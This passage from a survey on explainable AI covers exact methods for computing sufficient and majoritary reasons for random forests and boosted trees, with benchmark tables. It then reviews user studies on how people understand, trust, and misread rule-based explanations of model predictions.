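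In experiments on 15 data sets, majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons the program found. But the program tried 50 random deletion orders and kept the shortest majoritary reason, while it computed only one sufficient reason. Because any majoritary reason can be reduced to a sufficient reason that is at least as short, the result shows the value of trying several orders.

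With a limit of ten minutes per instance, the program found a smallest sufficient reason for only ten instances, all from COMPAS. Smallest majoritary reasons were easier to find, except for the 85-tree forest that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. For that forest, the best approximation of a smallest majoritary reason after ten seconds was much shorter than the sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) has since expressed the search for majoritary reasons in a language where the user states the requirements and a solver finds the sets that meet them.

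### Boosted trees

Boosted trees add up scores instead of counting votes, so a path through one tree fixes only that tree's part of the total. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) treats checking whether a rule is sufficient as an optimization problem. The solver searches for values of the features outside the rule that most favor another class. If that class still scores lower than the predicted class, the rule is sufficient.

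PyXAI also offers a *tree-specific* explanation, which is faster to compute because it only requires adding up the worst score each tree could contribute. The explanation still guarantees the prediction, but the trees' worst scores may not be possible for the same input. Suppose one tree adds 1 for a new thread and subtracts 1 for a follow-up, and another does the reverse. Their scores always sum to 0, but without a condition on thread, the calculation gives a worst-case total of −2. The explanation may therefore keep a condition on thread that the prediction doesn't need.

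### How far do exact methods reach?

The inflated explanations that took Izza and colleagues about seven seconds each were for forests with trees up to ten tests deep. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* instead converts the forest into a logical circuit, which can be slow, and then uses the circuit to list all the sufficient reasons for each prediction. The selected results below are averages for forests with at most four tests per path.

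| Data set | Features | Trees | Seconds to build the circuit for one class | Sufficient reasons per prediction | Seconds to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 4 | 1.0 | under 0.001 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 50 | 126 | 3.8 | 0.002 |
| Appendicitis | 7 | 100 | 2,056 | 6.4 | 0.01 |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 40.3 | 1.3 |
| Ring | 20 | 25 | 512 | 132.0 | 7.4 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 | 761.0 | 77.3 |

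Building the circuit makes sense if many predictions need explaining, because it only has to be built once. The circuit also gives the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction. That number averaged below two on each of the 19 data sets tested.

Researchers have become more cautious about using solvers to explain larger models. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) reported that solvers could explain forests with thousands of nodes, a size it described as typical of practical applications. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) says that solver-based methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous. The paper turns to ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure.

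A prediction can also have several reasons, and being able to compute them doesn't settle which one to report. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) choose the one that applies most broadly. They argue that someone who sees only one reason is most likely to find this one sensible.

When exact methods take too long, a surrogate is the usual fallback, but forests are difficult to imitate too. In LORE's experiments with forests of 100 trees, the surrogate gave the instance being explained a different class from the forest in 6% to 10% of cases, depending on the data set. Even if a solver is too slow to find a reason from scratch, it can test LORE's rule against the whole forest in a single check, as it can an anchor.

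## Do people understand and use such rules well?

A proof or a solver can establish that a rule describes a model correctly, but only experiments can show whether people use the rule correctly. These experiments measure four main outcomes, which don't necessarily improve together: whether people can predict the model's output, how quickly they do so, whether they trust the model, and whether they make better decisions with its help.

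### Predicting the model's output

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 online participants to predict a neural network's output using a surrogate model. One group saw a tree with two or three levels of tests, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a mixture of the two. Each participant classified 40 mushrooms or wines by six features, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory.

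Participants who could see the tree matched the network's output for 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. From memory, they matched it for 63.9% of both, compared with 50% for guessing. The tree agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. If mistakes were equally common in all cases, participants misread the visible tree about 14% of the time for mushrooms and 19% for wines. They had to find the right path themselves, whereas a reader of a path rule is given the path.

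The participants who saw weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. For wines, they did better from memory than the tree group (72.3% against 63.9%). For mushrooms, the tree group did better when the explanations were visible (78.7% against 65.6%), probably in part because the mushroom data are less linear. In a preliminary study with 24 students, one participant remembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. A mistake like that can send a reader down the wrong branch, whereas a slightly wrong weight often leaves the result unchanged.

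These scores come only from people who passed a short comprehension test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded the 300 who failed it, almost as many as they kept. The test covered the interface and both kinds of explanation, so we can't tell from the total how many people had trouble with the trees.

Participants also tried to alter the network's output by changing one feature. For wines, the tree group succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the group with weights. In the preliminary study, people with trees often moved a feature across the threshold at the first or last test on the path. This fails if the condition is redundant, like the thread condition for a short follow-up from a known author. For wines, the main problem seems to have been that the surrogate's thresholds didn't match the network's, as with LORE's counterfactual rules.

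An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues measured speed as well as accuracy. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people, and they could answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. The fifth column below is the product of the two columns before it, so it is approximate.

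| Data set | Explanations seen | Questions answered | Answers that were correct | Correct answers out of all questions | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Adult | One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Adult | One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Adult | Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Adult | Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 10.5 |
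| Recidivism | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism | One from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Recidivism | One anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | Two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism | Two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 19.2 |

The students were faster with anchors in every comparison, and they were rarely wrong when they answered. But they answered fewer questions with anchors, and each time they gave more correct answers in total with LIME's weights. Anchors are therefore the better choice where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Path rules should have the same advantage, because a reader can check whether a new email satisfies the conditions and give no answer if it doesn't.

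The layout of the rules also affects how well people use them. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave inexperienced users the same kinds of problems in different formats. Users answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their classes, than with trees or written rules. However, these users worked with whole models, and someone who needs only the rule for one prediction has much less to search through.

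### Trust and better decisions

A good explanation of a biased model should make people trust it less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations, including Anchors, on the same seven loan recommendations from a biased model. Comprehension and trust were inversely related, so a display that people understand well can make them trust such a model less.

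Rules may also have little effect on trust. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), a study of predictions about business processes, rules did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the model or how confident they were in their decisions. Counterfactual explanations improved task performance, but participants found them less simple and less satisfying.

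The most detailed evidence on decisions comes from *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with 45 people each. Participants imagined having type 1 diabetes, and a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw a rule that gave the threshold, such as a temperature, at which the advice would change. Another saw two similar past cases, one with the same advice and one with different advice. A third saw no explanation.

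In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The rules group was significantly better at naming the factor, although people without explanations got nearly 70% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Rules did not significantly improve predictions of the advice. The rules group reported a better understanding of the system than the group without explanations did, but across all participants, reported understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = −0.007).

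In the second experiment, the system gave wrong advice a third of the time, and participants learned this from feedback. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, even when it was wrong, and did not make significantly more correct decisions. The effect of rules on following advice was barely significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers excluded one person who had rejected two thirds of the advice. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

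Several participants told van der Waa and colleagues that they wanted to know why a rule held. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said they were hard to understand and lacked "reasoning". Shortening a path rule won't satisfy the second group, because a tree contains only the tests that its learning algorithm selected, with no explanation of why those features should matter.

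### Are shorter rules better?

Izza and colleagues assume that shorter explanations are better when they object to redundant conditions, but experiments only partly support this. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, object to equating comprehensibility with small size, because this can lead to trees too simple to be accurate or comprehensible. They surveyed 69 people with 98 questions about trees. How deep into the tree a person had to go to answer a question mattered most.

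This result favors short paths over small trees. It also suggests that a reduced rule helps mainly when it is shown instead of the tree. Someone who follows the email tree from the root has to go through the thread test before the author test, whether or not the prediction depends on it.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two levels and trees with three. That is a difference of only one test, so the result doesn't show whether people would benefit from a cut from eleven conditions to seven, which is about what reduction achieved for the Adult data. A rule may also be too short. van der Waa and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with too many factors made people rely too heavily on the system, and those with too few made them rely too heavily on themselves.

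People may also prefer longer rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports five crowdsourcing experiments, with thousands of responses, in which participants compared the plausibility of two machine-generated rules, usually a shorter one and a longer one. They showed no strong preference for the shorter rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred the longer ones.

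One possible explanation is the *conjunction fallacy*, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that covers the same cases and more. Emails that are short and from a known author can't be more common than short emails, but the longer description may sound more like an email that someone would read. If a rule has no exceptions, extra detail adds no certainty and only reduces the number of inputs the rule covers.

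People can find a rule plausible and still use it incorrectly. With the meningitis tree discussed earlier, a doctor might find the full path more plausible than the reduced rule because the path includes symptoms, and then wrongly expect the tree to give a different answer for a patient who isn't vomiting. To test this, an experiment would have to ask doctors to predict the tree's output for other patients as well as rate the rules.

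### What do readers make of an absent feature?

A feature that a path rule leaves out may still matter for other predictions. We found no experiments that directly test whether readers understand this, but several studies test closely related questions.

The students who used anchors had to apply them to people who differed from the original person in features the anchor left out. They nearly always answered correctly after seeing one anchor, so they evidently didn't require those features to match. But they all had some training in machine learning, and the questions were about individual predictions rather than which features the model used overall.

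Readers without such training often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for either a decision tree or a logistic regression model. Participants judged statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One kind of explanation described a change to two features that would alter a prediction. Only 39% recognized that they couldn't infer from this whether those two features were the most influential. For the other three kinds, which included a drawing of the tree, even fewer people recognized what they couldn't infer.

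One of the other displays was a chart of each feature's importance to the whole model. If a feature has no importance on such a chart, the model ignores it. Someone used to these charts could easily assume that the model also ignores any feature missing from a path rule.

Interviews give some idea of how people reach such conclusions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored credit applications. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. The explanation didn't mention the number of loans, and one person took this as further evidence that the current number had helped the applicant. Seeing other explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot explained why a conclusion didn't follow and then supplied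 an explanation that did answer the question. This significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported conclusions.

None of these experiments compared physicians, loan applicants and developers reading the same rule. Some evidence suggests that their needs differ. Xuan and colleagues cite research in which clinicians wanted both the reasons for a particular case and information about the model's general behavior, and a path rule gives them only the reasons for the case. Xuan and colleagues also mention earlier work that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists, so technical training may not prevent misreadings.

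A direct test could use the email tree. Participants would see a short email from a known author that starts a new thread, together with the rule "if length is short and thread is new, predict reads", but not the tree. They would then judge three statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the rule. Each interpretation of the rule would lead to a different set of answers.

| How the participant reads the rule | "A short email in a new thread from an unknown author gets 'reads'" | "Two short follow-ups that differ only in author get the same class" | "A short follow-up gets 'skips'" |
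|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | True | Cannot infer | Cannot infer |
| As showing that the model ignores author | True | True | Cannot infer |
| As applying only to known authors | Cannot infer | Cannot infer | Cannot infer |
| As "if and only if" | True | True | True |

The screening test in *Editable XAI* (2026) has a question similar to the first statement. Readers must decide whether a 35-year-old woman is "young" under a rule that appears to test only age, so they have to realize that her sex makes no difference. A full experiment would also need the second statement, because someone who thinks the model doesn't use the author feature would still get the first one right.

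The researchers should replace the features and classes with invented names, since participants might otherwise answer from their own experience of email. They should also keep participants who misread the rule, because the experiment is meant to measure those mistakes. Half of the participants could also see a sentence saying that the author feature may still affect the prediction for other emails. If they did better on the second statement, adding that sentence would be an easy way to prevent the mistake.
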